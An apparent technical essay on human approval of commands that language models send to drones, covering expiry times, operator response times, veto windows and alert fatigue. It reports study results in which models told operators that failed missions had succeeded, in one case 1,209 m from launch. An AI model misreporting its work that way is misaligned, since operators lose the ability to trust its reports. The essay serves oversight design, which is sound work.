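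An operator-present signal shows that someone is at the controls, but not that they have read anything. ADOS MCP accepts either this signal or a signed confirmation, and requires one of them even from a program on the drone's own computer. A signed confirmation is better evidence because it can link the answer to a particular request and to the holder of a particular key.

| Way to reach the operator | What an answer proves | What remains uncertain |
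|---|---|---|
| Prompt in the chat client | The host application sent an answer | Whether a person or a script gave it |
| Page run by the tool server | Someone with that login answered this request | Whether the model can operate the same browser |
| Ground-station button | Someone with access to that program pressed it | Whether the model's software has access too |
| Physical switch | Someone at the controller moved it | Who it was, and which request they meant |
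| Operator-present signal | Someone is at the controls | Whether they have read the request |
| Signed confirmation | Someone used a particular key to approve this request | Whether other people or programs can use the key |

For the warehouse survey, a page on the operator's own tablet is probably enough. It can show a picture, which a switch can't, and it identifies the person who answered. If the tablet is shared, or the command is unusually dangerous, the designer could also require a press on the controller.

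### What makes an approval valid

An approval should cover one command, with its exact arguments, on one named aircraft. If the operator approves a flight to the gate at 30 m, that approval must not authorize a flight at 15 m or by a second drone. The Model Context Protocol recommends that the server protect three items against tampering and check them when the operator's answer arrives: the user's identity, a short expiry time, and a digest (a short code computed from the call's main arguments). If anyone changes those arguments, the digest no longer matches. These checks do not stop someone from using the same approval twice, so the server must also record that it has been used.

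*The Verifiable Action Card* (2026) applies a similar rule to web browsers that AI agents control. The software builds the request from the actual pending action, shows it outside the web page, and checks that the action it carries out is the one the user approved. In Bindschaedler and colleagues' design, a reviewer can also edit the action, and the approval then covers the edited version. If a reviewer changes a drone's height from 15 m to 30 m, its path changes, so the server should check the new path against the flight limits and show it to the operator before the drone flies it.

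Exact matching is enough for many office tasks, such as processing an invoice, because the risk does not change while the approver decides. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026), a design for business software, saves the complete call during the wait and then resumes it with the same arguments. A flight over the car park can become more dangerous during the wait, even though its coordinates stay the same. The business design also lets the agent work on other tasks while a request is open, but a drone's tool server should not let the model move the aircraft during that time, because the path on the operator's screen would start in the wrong place.

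The designer can estimate how long an approval should last. Suppose the drone is waiting at the edge of the roof, and the nearest person is a distance *d* from the strip of ground that must stay clear. If people walk at speed *v*, and the drone needs to cover a length *L* at speed *s*, the time available for an answer is

*t* = *d*/*v* − *L*/*s*.

If the nearest person is 42 m from the strip and walks at 1.4 m/s, they could reach it in 30 seconds. The drone takes 12 seconds to cross 60 m at 5 m/s, which leaves 18 seconds from when the camera took the picture for the request to arrive and the operator to answer. A car entering at 5 m/s would reach the strip in just over 8 seconds, before the drone could finish crossing, so no expiry time is short enough to allow for cars. Someone would have to close the gate, or the drone would need to stop by itself when a vehicle appeared. The 18-second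 estimate also assumes that the camera has found everybody, which is a reason to choose a shorter expiry time.

Some changes should cancel the approval before it expires, such as a new person in or near the path, a drone that has drifted several metres from its starting point, or a battery too low to finish the leg and return. The server should check for these changes immediately before it releases the command, and it should treat missing information as a change. DroneServer refuses commands that start a movement when its telemetry is out of date but still accepts those that recover the aircraft, and the same rule would work for approvals. Cancelling the approval no longer helps once the drone has set off, so the operator or the autopilot has to stop the flight.

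Reusing an earlier approval saves time but is rarely safe in flight. Bindschaedler and colleagues allow it when a new case matches an old one exactly, with a fresh record each time. They warn that the comparison must include everything relevant to the decision, unless another check covers what it leaves out. At the car park, the relevant facts include who is walking there, which changes every few seconds.

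If nobody answers in time, the server should refuse the held command. *ClawGuard* (2026), a security system for software agents, does this and records the event. The Model Context Protocol distinguishes a user who declines from one who closes the window or whose page fails to load, and suggests that the server might ask again later in the latter cases. For a flight command, all of these should count as refusals. The protocol's forms can also contain default values, which the host should fill in before the user sees the form. If an "approve" box is set to true by default, the operator could therefore see it already ticked.

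The log should record the command and its arguments, the aircraft, the person who answered, the answer, and the times of the command and the answer. It should also keep the picture and map that the operator saw. Without them, an investigator can tell that somebody approved the flight but not whether the people in the car park were visible on the screen. Even a complete record will omit what an operator on site saw by looking up. ADOS MCP blocks changes when it can't write to its audit trail, which is a good rule for commands awaiting approval. Commands to land, hold position or return need an exemption, because otherwise a full disk could keep the drone in the air.

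### What the operator needs to see

The DroneServer results are a strong argument against letting the model write the approval request, even though it can explain its plan fluently. The models reported 62 of the 124 failed trials to the operator as successes. In one closing message, a model declared the mission complete and also gave the drone's position, which was 1,209 m from the launch point.

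Ramos Silva and Burke read all 62 transcripts. In 34 cases, nothing from the server supported the claim. In 23, the model had taken a true message to mean more than it did, usually by treating "success" as confirmation that the drone had arrived. In the other 5, the server had wrongly reported that the mission was complete. The request should therefore use measured positions, heights and times, and avoid status words such as "success", even when they come from the server.

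The operator also needs to know how the system interpreted the original instruction. In *Human-Friendly Control of Drones and Drone Swarms Using Natural Language*, De Cubber and Doroftei (2026), from Belgium's Royal Military Academy, propose a design for this. Software turns a command such as "observe the area north of the building" into a structured task with a type, a place and any limits the operator mentioned. The operator can inspect this task and a summary of the planned actions before the flight. The paper is conceptual and reports no experiment. The design seems most useful for plan approval, where an operator might notice that the system has chosen the wrong car park. It is less useful for approving a single command in flight, because the drone may be about to fly over people even if the system interpreted the instruction correctly.

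When the drone is already flying, the approval request should include a map of its position, its predicted path and known obstacles such as cranes. The server should draw the path from current telemetry, not from the model's estimate of the drone's position. The request should also include a timestamped live image of the ground under the path, so the system may need to turn the camera before sending it. If part of the path is out of view, the request should indicate where an operator on site should look.

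The confirmation message should also state the command's consequence in plain words, as DroneServer's does. The server can fill in a fixed sentence for each type of command, so that manipulated input can't change the wording. The model's explanation can appear below, labelled as the model's, in case it mentions a danger, but its assurance that the area is clear is not evidence.

An operator can have detailed information on screen and still not understand why a command is on hold. In *Collaborative LLM-Based Agents for Autonomous Multi-UAV Mission Execution*, Ludwig, Tuohy and Finnigan tested a system with three drones in four live flights. The operator's screen had a map, telemetry and a chat log from which the operator could open the exact text sent to the model and the model's output. In two flights, the coordinating agent declined to take control from the safety pilots after take-off,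 and the operator kept repeating the command. In one of these flights, the agent reported that safety conditions were unmet, and the researchers later suspected a discrepancy in the altitude readings. They concluded that the system needed clearer confirmation and another way to take control. A short line naming the failed condition and the measured value would probably have helped more than access to the model's full output.

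### Two requests for the same flight

It is 16:58 at the warehouse, and the model wants to photograph the car park from 15 m. A chat client might display this:

> The assistant wants to use go_to_location (52.41170, −1.77780, 15). This will give sharper images, and the area is safe to fly over. Allow?
>
> Yes / Always / No

The operator can't tell from the coordinates that the point is in the car park. The claim that the area is safe comes from the model, and the operator has nothing to check it against. The request also leaves out which drone it is for and how long the answer will remain valid. The "Always" option is the worst part because it would cover later flights over places the operator hasn't seen. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), which compares 15 agent systems, notes that some let users set rules so that chosen actions no longer need approval.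 Such a rule can be reasonable for a command that runs software tests, but the danger of a "go to" command depends on the destination.

A better request would appear on the operator's tablet:

For example, the person might see the question "Drone 1: fly across the car park at 15 m?" above a map and a live picture. The map shows the drone at the edge of the roof, a 60 m line to the far fence, and the crane 35 m from the line. The picture, taken 2 seconds ago, has two people marked, the nearest 42 m from the strip that must stay clear. Below it, the person reads that the drone will spend 12 seconds above the car park and that, if a motor fails there, it will fall on whatever is below. The person is also told to look at the staff entrance before answering, because the camera cannot see it. They can refuse or approve this flight once, and the server will refuse if they do not answer within 16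 seconds.

Someone in a distant office who saw only the picture might approve. The operator on site knows that the shift ends at 17:00 and can see people gathering inside the staff entrance, so they refuse. The server needs to send the model the reason, for example "people are about to enter the car park; continue with the roof". In DroneServer's routine missions, when the server refused a command and explained the rule, the models still passed 10 of 12 trials on ArduPilot and 12 of 15 on PX4. Those refusals came from fixed rules, and a person's reason may be harder for a model to act on, but an operator need not assume that refusing one command will end the survey.

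## What the drone does while it waits for an answer

The operator at the warehouse had 16 seconds to answer the request to cross the car park. During that time the drone hovered at the edge of the roof, draining its battery, while people kept walking below. The length of such waits determines where the drone should stop and how many requests it can make on one battery charge. Some dangers are over before anyone could answer, so approval can't be used for them.

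### Where the time goes

In *I gave Claude a $100 drone and some instructions*, Gorpynich (2026) had Anthropic's model Claude search a room for a picture on the wall using a Ryze Tello, a small quadcopter with a forward camera and no obstacle sensor. Each step began with a camera image, which took about 0.5 seconds to arrive. Software on a laptop estimated distances from the image in 0.1 seconds, Claude took 5.6 seconds to choose a move, and the drone took another 2 to 3 seconds to carry it out. Each step lasted about 9 seconds, so the drone spent roughly two-thirds of its time waiting for a command, even with no human approving commands. The radio link added little delay at this range, since a status query over Wi-Fi took 51 milliseconds round trip.

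Models can respond faster when they work from text, as in DroneServer, where the median turn took 0.6 to 3.1 seconds. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Real-Time UAV Control* (2025) reports only 300 to 500 milliseconds from a spoken command to its execution on a small indoor drone. That is surprisingly quick for a system that uses a cloud model twice, once to interpret the command and once to write the code, so designers should time their own system before relying on such a figure.

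An approval step adds the time a person takes to notice the request, understand it and answer. The tool server can release the held command as soon as the person approves it, but a refusal adds a second model turn because the model has to choose something else to do. With Gorpynich's timings, that turn would keep the drone hovering for about six more seconds.

### How long people take

The closest evidence comes from remote pilots responding to traffic alerts. Guendel, Kuffner and Maki (2017), in *A Model of Unmanned Aircraft Pilot Detect and Avoid Maneuver Decisions*, tested 26 pilots of unmanned aircraft in one simulator experiment and 27 in another. When an alert showed that another aircraft would come too close, the pilot had to choose a manoeuvre, ask a simulated air traffic controller for permission, and enter the manoeuvre at the workstation.

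The researchers then fitted a probability distribution to each stage. Noticing the alert and forming a plan took 5 seconds on average, and entering the manoeuvre took 3. Getting permission took 11 seconds, based on recordings of live radio calls in a NASA experiment. Pilots could skip this stage if the alert was urgent. Most approval requests have no such stage, but an operator in a distant office would add one by phoning the site to ask whether the car park is clear.

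Without the controller, the fitted model gives the chance that an answer takes longer than *t* seconds as

*P*(*T* > *t*) = (5e^(−*t*/5) − 3e^(−*t*/3)) / 2.

Answers take 8 seconds on average, but 11% take longer than 15 seconds and 5% take longer than 19. These figures apply to an attentive operator, since the pilots knew that traffic was coming. Guendel and colleagues suspected this made them quicker than they would be at work. But pressing "approve" takes less time than typing a new heading.

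Part of the delay depends on what the screen shows. In the first experiment, pilots took an average of 4.4 seconds to respond when the other aircraft was flying level and 8.6 seconds when it was climbing or descending, which is harder to judge on a map seen from above. The averages were much closer in the second experiment, at 3.6 and 4.5 seconds. A request to descend over the car park should probably include a side view as well as a map.

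Busy pilots took much longer. *An Evaluation of Detect and Avoid (DAA) Displays for Unmanned Aircraft Systems* describes a 2015 simulation by Fern, Rorie and colleagues in which 12 military pilots flew 37-minute missions while answering chat messages and working through checklists. Across the 261 alerts they responded to, the pilots took an average of 19 seconds to start entering a manoeuvre. They sent the final version after 34 seconds with an advanced display and 42 seconds with a basic one.

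Fern and colleagues report the spread only as standard errors, of about 3.4 seconds. With 12 pilots, this implies that the pilots' averages had a standard deviation of about 12 seconds, so the slowest pilot may well have averaged a minute. The pilots probably chose to take some of that time, because most alerts appeared well over a minute before the two aircraft would have been closest. Even so, an operator who answers emails during the survey is probably more like these pilots than the attentive ones.

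Drivers' response times can vary widely even when nothing urgent is happening. In a motorway simulation described by Claims Journal (2017), 26 people aged 20 to 52 took over from an automated car at 70 mph whenever a request appeared. They took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, and were slower if they had been busy with another task. A drone flying at 5 m/s would travel about 10 m in the shortest of those times and 130 m in the longest. The researchers, Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton, advise designers to consider the whole range of response times, not just the average, according to the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017).

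Aviation has sometimes accounted for the slowest responses by assuming a long fixed delay. *A Methodology for Quantifying Response Times for Deconfliction Actions Through ATC Communications* gives the example of a safety panel at the International Civil Aviation Organization, which allowed 30 seconds for a pilot to react to a critical instruction from a controller. Thirty seconds is also a reasonable planning figure for an attentive drone operator, because fewer than 1% of answers take longer under the fitted model.

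The table combines Gorpynich's timings with those of the attentive pilots.

| Part of the delay | Time | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| Receiving the picture and estimating distances | 0.6 s | Tello in a room |
| Model turn | 5.6 s | Claude, working from a picture |
| Radio link, there and back | 0.05 s | The Tello's own Wi-Fi |
| Noticing the request and deciding | 5 s on average | Remote pilots in a simulator |
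| Entering the answer | 3 s on average | Remote pilots in a simulator |
| Carrying out the move | 2 to 3 s | Tello in a room |

The total time from the picture to the end of one short move is about 17 seconds. It will be longer over a slow mobile connection or when several drones send requests at once.

### How far everything moves in that time

The next table shows how far a walking person and the helicopter travel during four possible delays. The person moves at 1.4 m/s, and the helicopter flies at 50 m/s, or 180 km/h.

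| Delay | Drone at 5 m/s | Drone at 10 m/s | Walking person | Helicopter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 s (average attentive answer) | 40 m | 80 m | 11 m | 400 m |
| 15 s | 75 m | 150 m | 21 m | 750 m |
| 30 s (cautious planning figure) | 150 m | 300 m | 42 m | 1,500 m |
| 42 s (busy pilots with a basic display) | 210 m | 420 m | 59 m | 2,100 m |

If the drone keeps flying at 10 m/s while the operator takes 15 seconds to decide, it will have travelled 150 m by the time the answer arrives and may be past the car park. If it stops instead, someone who was 21 m from its path in the picture could be directly under that path when the answer arrives. A helicopter too far away to hear when the request appeared could be overhead within half a minute, and a camera pointing at the ground would not show it.

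The operator may also see an old picture. If the request reuses the picture Claude used to choose the move, that picture is already about six seconds old when the operator sees it, and 14 seconds old by the time of an average answer. A person can walk 20 m in 14 seconds. The request therefore needs a new picture that keeps updating until the operator answers.

Asking before the drone reaches the car park avoids a stop but makes the approval less reliable. The earlier formula for how long an approval can last assumed that the drone was waiting at the edge of the strip it had to cross. If it is still a distance *x* away, the formula becomes

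*t* = *d*/*v* − (*L* + *x*)/*s*.

In the earlier example of a crossing at 5 m/s, the operator had 18 seconds to answer when the drone was at the edge. If the server asks when the drone is 50 m away, the operator has only 8 seconds. By the fitted model, about 94% of attentive answers arrive within 18 seconds, but only 60% within 8.

A parked lorry or a mast stays where it is, so the server can ask about it much earlier. To have 95% of answers before the drone needs to brake, the server should ask roughly 100 m before the drone reaches the obstacle at 5 m/s, or 210 m before at 10 m/s, assuming the drone brakes at 2.5 m/s². On a site with a fence 300 m from the launch point, 210 m is often impractical, which is a good reason to fly slowly on any leg that leads to a request.

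When people are moving, the server can split the message in two. A mark on the map might first show that the drone will reach the car park in 20 seconds, which gives the operator time to look up. The request, with a current picture, would appear only once the drone has stopped at the edge.

A NASA simulation offers some support for this. *Piloted "Well Clear" Performance Evaluation of Detect-and-Avoid Systems with Suggestive Guidance* (Mueller, Santiago and Watza, 2016) tested four traffic displays with 16 military pilots. Two showed dangerous headings and heights as coloured bands. Pilots could watch a red band grow towards their course, and were often ready to act as soon as the alert came. With these displays, they lost safe separation in about 5% of encounters, compared with nearly 20% when the display showed traffic and alerts without guidance. The bands also showed pilots where to turn,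 so early notice explains only part of the difference.

### What waiting costs the battery

A hovering quadcopter uses about as much power as one in slow flight, but it makes no progress. If it waits 15 seconds for each of twenty answers, it hovers for five minutes, a sixth of a 30-minute battery. An average wait of 8 seconds would reduce the total to under three minutes. At the pace of Fern and colleagues' busy pilots, the waits would total 11 to 14 minutes, more than a third of the flight.

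The average answer time matters more here than it does for safety. Over twenty requests, quick and slow answers partly cancel out, and the fitted model gives a total of 160 seconds with a standard deviation of only 26. Answers don't average out this way in a single crossing of the car park, so one slow answer can make the picture wrong.

Waiting for the model can use as much battery as waiting for the operator. At Gorpynich's speeds, a drone on a survey in which Claude chose each of 50 points would spend just over five minutes waiting for pictures and decisions. To save battery, a designer should first let the autopilot fly approved routes without a model turn at every point.

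The tool server also needs a limit on how long the drone can wait. This is the remaining flight time, minus the time needed to get home and a reserve. With eight minutes of battery left, a two-minute flight home and a five-minute reserve, the drone can hover for one minute. The countdown on the operator's screen should never exceed this limit.

### Hovering, slowing down, carrying on or landing

The drone has four reasonable ways to spend the wait.

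| Behaviour | Main advantage | Main drawback | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hover before the hazard | The path on the screen stays correct | Uses battery | Short waits by a multirotor |
| Slow down on the way | May avoid a stop | The drone gets closer while nobody has decided | Hazards that stay still |
| Continue on an approved part | Loses no time | The picture and the start of the held leg may change | Routes with work left elsewhere |
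| Land | Uses almost no battery | Needs clear ground and a new take-off | Waits of several minutes |

Hovering is the simplest choice for the car park. The drone should stop before it reaches the people, because a motor failure during the wait would drop it on whatever is below. Hovering for 15 seconds in the middle of the crossing would increase the time during which it could fall on someone from 12 seconds to 27.

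Halving the drone's speed while it waits can cut the chance that it has to stop by much more than half. Suppose the server requests approval when the drone is 50 m from the point where it must stop if no answer has arrived. At 5 m/s the drone gets there in 10 seconds, when 28% of answers are still missing according to the fitted model. At 2.5 m/s it takes 20 seconds, and only 4% are still missing. The slower drone also has more room to brake.

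The model should not move the drone while a request is open, but the autopilot can finish a leg that the operator has already approved. The request must then show the leg awaiting approval as starting where the approved leg ends, and the drone must stop at that point if the operator has not answered.

Landing makes sense when the operator knows the wait will be long. If workers will be crossing the car park until 17:10, hovering from 16:58 would use 12 minutes of battery. The drone could instead finish the roof or land on the fenced strip behind the warehouse. If it lands, taking off again needs its own approval.

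Some places are bad for waiting even when nobody is below, such as outside the neighbour's windows or near the crane, whose jib may swing. The designer should mark waiting points in the plan, and the server should stop the drone at one before asking for approval. If a trigger holds a command when the drone is in a bad place, the drone can usually return to the last waiting point along the path it just flew. That path was clear of fixed obstacles a moment ago, though people may have moved into it.

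Fixed-wing aircraft cannot hover, so they have to circle. The radius of the circle is

*r* = *v*²/(*g* tan *φ*),

where *v* is the speed, *g* is the acceleration due to gravity and *φ* is the bank angle. An aircraft flying at 18 m/s with a bank of 30 degrees needs a circle about 115 m across and takes 20 seconds to complete it. All of that space has to be free of people and obstacles.

Circling also delays an approved command, because the aircraft can leave for the held leg only when it points in roughly the right direction. If the answer comes just after that moment, the aircraft has to fly almost a full lap first. An 18-second approval could expire before the crossing starts. For fixed-wing aircraft, it is usually better to decide on the crossing in the plan, or to forbid routes that depend on who is below.

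### When nobody answers

The server refuses a held command when its time runs out, but the drone still needs a next action. A single missed deadline is weak evidence that something is wrong, because even an attentive operator would answer too late about 9% of the time under the warehouse's 16-second limit, based on the fitted model. So after one missed deadline, the drone can skip the car park and continue with the roof.

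Two missed deadlines in a row are more worrying than one. If slow answers were random, an attentive operator would miss two in a row less than 1% of the time, so the operator is more likely to be busy, to have walked away or to be unable to see the requests. The drone should then return, because the rest of the mission also relies on someone who can take over. An explicit refusal is different because it shows that the operator is there.

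If the drone cannot return, it has to land before its battery runs out. The indoor drone in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Real-Time UAV Control* hovers when a command fails and lands once its charge drops below 15%, whatever the user has ordered. An outdoor drone needs a higher threshold if it has to reach one of the safe landing places first.

A lost connection can look like a silent operator, so the server should check which link has failed:

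- If the server loses the model, the drone can hold position while the operator decides whether to bring it home. The operator can still send commands from the ground station.
- If the server loses the operator's tablet, no approval can arrive. The server should cancel open requests at once, without waiting for the countdown, and bring the drone back unless the operator reconnects quickly.
- If the aircraft loses the server, only the autopilot can act. It needs a failsafe that starts by itself, because otherwise a drone that was waiting for an answer would hover until its battery ran low.

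Ramos Silva and Burke set the link-loss failsafe on their ArduPilot and PX4 aircraft to land, which is sensible inside a netted cage. The operator at the warehouse site would have to choose before take-off whether the drone should land or return, taking the crane and the car park into account.

Continuing through a lost connection can also be useful. In one of Ramos Silva and Burke's simulated tests, a script started a 38-minute mission and then lost contact for four minutes. The server kept flying the drone and completed the mission. If such a mission includes a leg over the car park, the server itself has to keep the stopping point, or the drone could cross while nobody can answer.

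When a connection returns, the server should find out where the drone is and make a new request instead of resending the old command. Gorpynich's software never repeats a movement command, because if the drone carried out "forward 50" and only the reply was lost, sending it again would move the drone twice. Repeating a command to fly to fixed coordinates would not move it further, but the approval may have expired.

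### Approval or a veto window

An approval step and a veto window differ only when the operator does not answer in time. The typical error is then to stop a harmless flight if the drone needs approval, or to allow a dangerous one if the drone proceeds unless the operator vetoes the flight.

The second error can be serious. With an eight-second countdown, under the fitted model, 40% of attentive operators would still be noticing the message, thinking or entering their answer when time ran out. Even if pressing "cancel" took exactly one second, about a quarter would be too late. A veto window can therefore let through dangerous commands that the operator intended to stop.

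The choice can be put as a comparison of costs. Suppose a share *p* of held commands is dangerous, running one of them costs *H*, and blocking a harmless command costs *W*. If the operator is equally likely to be silent in both cases, each silence costs *pH* on average with a veto window and (1 − *p*)*W* with an approval step. The veto window is cheaper only if

*H*/*W* < (1 − *p*)/*p*.

If one command in a hundred is dangerous, the right-hand side is 99. If a needless block wastes one minute of flying, the veto window is worthwhile only if the harm from a dangerous command is no worse than losing 99 minutes. That makes it suitable when the worst likely harm is a blurred photograph, but not when someone could be injured.

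A longer window reduces the danger but removes much of the benefit. With a 30-second window, fewer than 1% of attentive answers would be late, but every harmless command would wait the full 30 seconds unless the operator could also release it early. By comparison, an approval step would take 8 seconds on average. The server should also start the countdown only after the operator's tablet confirms that the message is on the screen. This deals with a lost connection, but not with an operator who is looking elsewhere.

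Veto windows are much better for recovery actions. If the battery is running low, the screen might show that the drone will return in ten seconds unless the operator cancels. An operator who knows that a helicopter is crossing the route home can briefly delay the return. If the operator does not respond, the drone comes back, which is usually safer than staying out. An urgent return should skip the ten-second wait.

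### Dangers that leave no time to ask

Approval can protect people only if the answer arrives before the danger develops. An attentive operator answers within 19 seconds 95% of the time, and the drone takes a few more seconds to make a short move or stop. Any hazard that can develop in less than about 20 seconds therefore needs another safeguard. For an operator with other duties, the limit is closer to a minute.

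Mueller and colleagues' results suggest a similar limit. As long as pilots had more than 20 seconds of warning, its length hardly changed how often they lost safe separation. With less than 20 seconds, they lost it in 40 of 75 encounters. Most of those losses followed a late turn by the other aircraft, so they reflect the lack of time more than the pilots' skill. None of the losses became a near-collision because the required separation was large, a margin that a drone passing a few metres from a crane doesn't have.

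| Danger | Approximate time available | Suitable response |
|---|---|---|
| Drone falls from 50 m after a motor failure | 3 s | Parachute that opens automatically |
| Person 5 m away walks towards the drone's path | 4 s | Automatic stop |
| Another drone approaches from 200 m, both flying at 10 m/s | 10 s | Automatic avoidance |
| Helicopter approaches from 1,500 m | 30 s | Immediate descent, ordered by the operator or started automatically |
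| Workers will leave the building in two minutes | 120 s | Approval of each crossing |
| A crane stands beside the planned route | Any time before take-off | Plan approval |

If a helicopter is 30 seconds away, a drone at 50 m that descends at 2.5 m/s needs 20 of those seconds to reach the ground, which leaves the operator only 10 seconds to notice the helicopter and react. A request to approve the descent would use up that time. The operator should have a single button that cancels any open request and brings the drone down.

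Dangers that develop quickly need software that keeps checking while the drone moves. Gorpynich's collision guard blocks any move that would end less than 0.35 m from an object in the camera's view. This is a useful check on Claude's choice, but it runs before the move starts, and the move lasts 2 to 3 seconds. A person can walk at least 2.8 m in that time, eight times the guard's margin. The DroneServer checks have the same limitation. They reject a bad command almost instantly but do not stop an aircraft already flying towards someone.

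The stop should therefore run on the aircraft, where it does not depend on the model or the radio link. Ramos Silva and Burke give a small example of the time this saves. After their real aircraft landed, its autopilot switched off the motors 1.3 to 5.0 seconds before the model commanded it to. They have also built collision avoidance between drones that uses a fixed response with no person involved.

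Crossing the car park needs both the operator's approval and an automatic stop. The operator can judge whether the next half-minute is a sensible time to cross, and the onboard software can stop the drone if someone steps out five seconds later. If the detector or the automatic stop is not working, the server should refuse the crossing without asking the operator, who could not react quickly enough to replace either one.

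## How repeated requests wear down attention, and how to ask less often

The operator at the warehouse refused the 16:58 crossing because they looked at the staff entrance before answering. If that request had come after thirty-nine harmless ones on the same flight, they might have pressed "approve" without looking up. Alert fatigue is the decline in an operator's attention as harmless requests accumulate. It can make an approval step fail even when the step holds the right commands and shows a current picture, so designers have to decide how often to ask as well as what to ask about.

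### What happened to 1,053 testers

The clearest measurement comes from software development, where coding agents ask for permission before they run commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked with the agent in a test environment and approved or refused its commands. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, instead of the real one. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but not that the test was about permissions.

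Only 143 testers refused the command, a catch rate (the share of dangerous commands that people refuse when asked to approve them) of 13.6%. The rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated reviewer, a language model that judges each command before it runs, blocked 89% of the same commands regardless of session length. Anthropic sells the product that this comparison favours, and published the result when it made automated review the default.

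Fatigue explains only part of the poor result. Early in a session, testers already approved about 83% of the dangerous commands. If a designer could keep every operator as fresh as those testers, the catch rate would rise from 13.6% to only about 17%. Anthropic also doesn't report whether it placed the dangerous command at random. Testers who got through 50 prompts may have been clicking quickly from the start, in which case repetition caused less of the fall in the catch rate than it appears to have.

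Testers also added little to what the automated reviewer caught. The reviewer blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers refused only 6 that it allowed. If a tester had checked every command the reviewer allowed, the catch rate would have risen from 89.0% to 89.6%.

In everyday use, people refuse 3% of Claude Code's permission prompts but 39% of the plans it presents. Neither figure measures how often people catch dangerous actions, because most commands are harmless, so a careful person would approve nearly all of them, and people often send back a plan because they want something different. But the 39% refusal rate is some evidence that many people read plans closely enough to object to them.

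Some people turn off the prompts. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips them, and 62% of users have used that mode or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, studied 290 public reports of coding agents that had misused files or could be made to. Weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 the user had set the agent to approve its own actions, and in 31 the prompt did not show what the command would do (some reports had both problems).

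For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed others, 107 of whom answered questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, but 33.6% said they had become less careful over time and 20.6% said they approved by default. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Another 22.4% of survey respondents said they refused to give blanket permission and preferred to decide each time. These figures are self-reported, and people probably overestimate how carefully they read.

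### How much of this applies to drones

A drone operator with a live picture has an advantage the testers lacked, because the picture can show the danger directly. Seeing that forty people are in a car park takes no special knowledge. Without a picture, the operator may do worse than the testers, who could at least tell a command to erase a disk from a command to list files.

The testers also had little to lose, because the code wasn't theirs and nobody would suffer if the agent destroyed it. A drone operator could injure someone and lose their licence, so they have good reason to look carefully. But people also approve harmful actions in their own work. Anthropic examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, and had a model grade the harm in each. Of the sessions in which users approved commands by hand, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly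 asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with automated review. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because flagged sessions are not typical of all use and users may have chosen automated review for easier or safer work.

Training should help operators recognise a hazard, but it doesn't guarantee that they will look at every request. They also have less time than the testers, who had no deadline like the 16 seconds at the warehouse. Few operators will see 50 requests in one half-hour flight, since that would take one every 36 seconds. Someone who flies all day could easily see that many, and Anthropic's experiment doesn't show whether attention recovers between flights.

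The 13.6% figure is therefore a poor forecast for drones. But it shows that a designer shouldn't assume a high catch rate just because the danger is obvious and the person is paid to be attentive.

### When fewer requests led to more approvals

People could set rules in advance, so that they only have to answer the requests that matter. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people from outside the software industry. Each supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions involving email, a trip to the airport and expenses. The tasks required 11 of these actions, and the other 7 went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 lounge pass.

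One group approved or refused every action. In another group, a model let 8 actions through and passed the other 10 to the person. The last group set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and reading private data.

| | Every action | Automated review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
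| Extra actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Extra actions approved when the person was asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Total time spent, including setting rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

Standing rules cut the number of requests by about 40%, but people who used them blocked 20.1 percentage points fewer of the extra actions than people who decided case by case (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). The rules didn't reliably save time either, because setting them took time.

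The main reason is that participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so most of the extra actions came back to them as requests, and they approved two-thirds of those. Of the 148 extra actions that went ahead, participants had approved 133, and "allow" rules had let through only 15. Even if participants had refused all 15, this group would have blocked only 46% of the extra actions.

It is less clear why they approved so many. "Never" rules had already removed some actions that people would have refused, which raises the approval rate among the rest but can't explain the low total, because the 39.6% includes everything those rules blocked. Perhaps people who had chosen "ask" took a request as a sign that their rule was working, and judged the action less strictly. Yan's experiment can't test this.

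The automated-review group is even more relevant to a drone. The model asked people to approve all 7 extra actions, which the user hadn't requested, and only 3 others. Removing harmless requests did not make people stricter with the rest, and they still approved 46% of the extra actions.

This result has two limitations. Eighteen actions in a few minutes are probably too few to cause much fatigue, so the experiment is weak evidence about a long day of requests. An extra action also isn't necessarily dangerous. In the group that decided everything, 30 of 34 people let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which was probably sensible. But participants reported high control under all three designs, so an operator's feeling of control is not evidence that an approval step works.

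### Older alarms

Alert fatigue was a problem in medicine and computer security long before AI agents. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues, 2006) reviewed studies of prescribing software and found that clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of its safety alerts. Many of these overrides were correct, because the alert didn't matter for that patient. But a clinician who has correctly dismissed dozens of alerts may assume the next one doesn't matter either and dismiss it too.

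People's responses to browser warnings depend heavily on the design. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) found that users clicked through 70% of Chrome's warnings about insecure connections, but only 33% of Firefox's. Attention can also fade quickly. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues (2015) recorded brain activity while people looked at security warnings, and saw a large drop in visual processing the second time a warning appeared. Warnings that changed their appearance held attention better. A designer could therefore give requests about people a different layout from requests about route changes.

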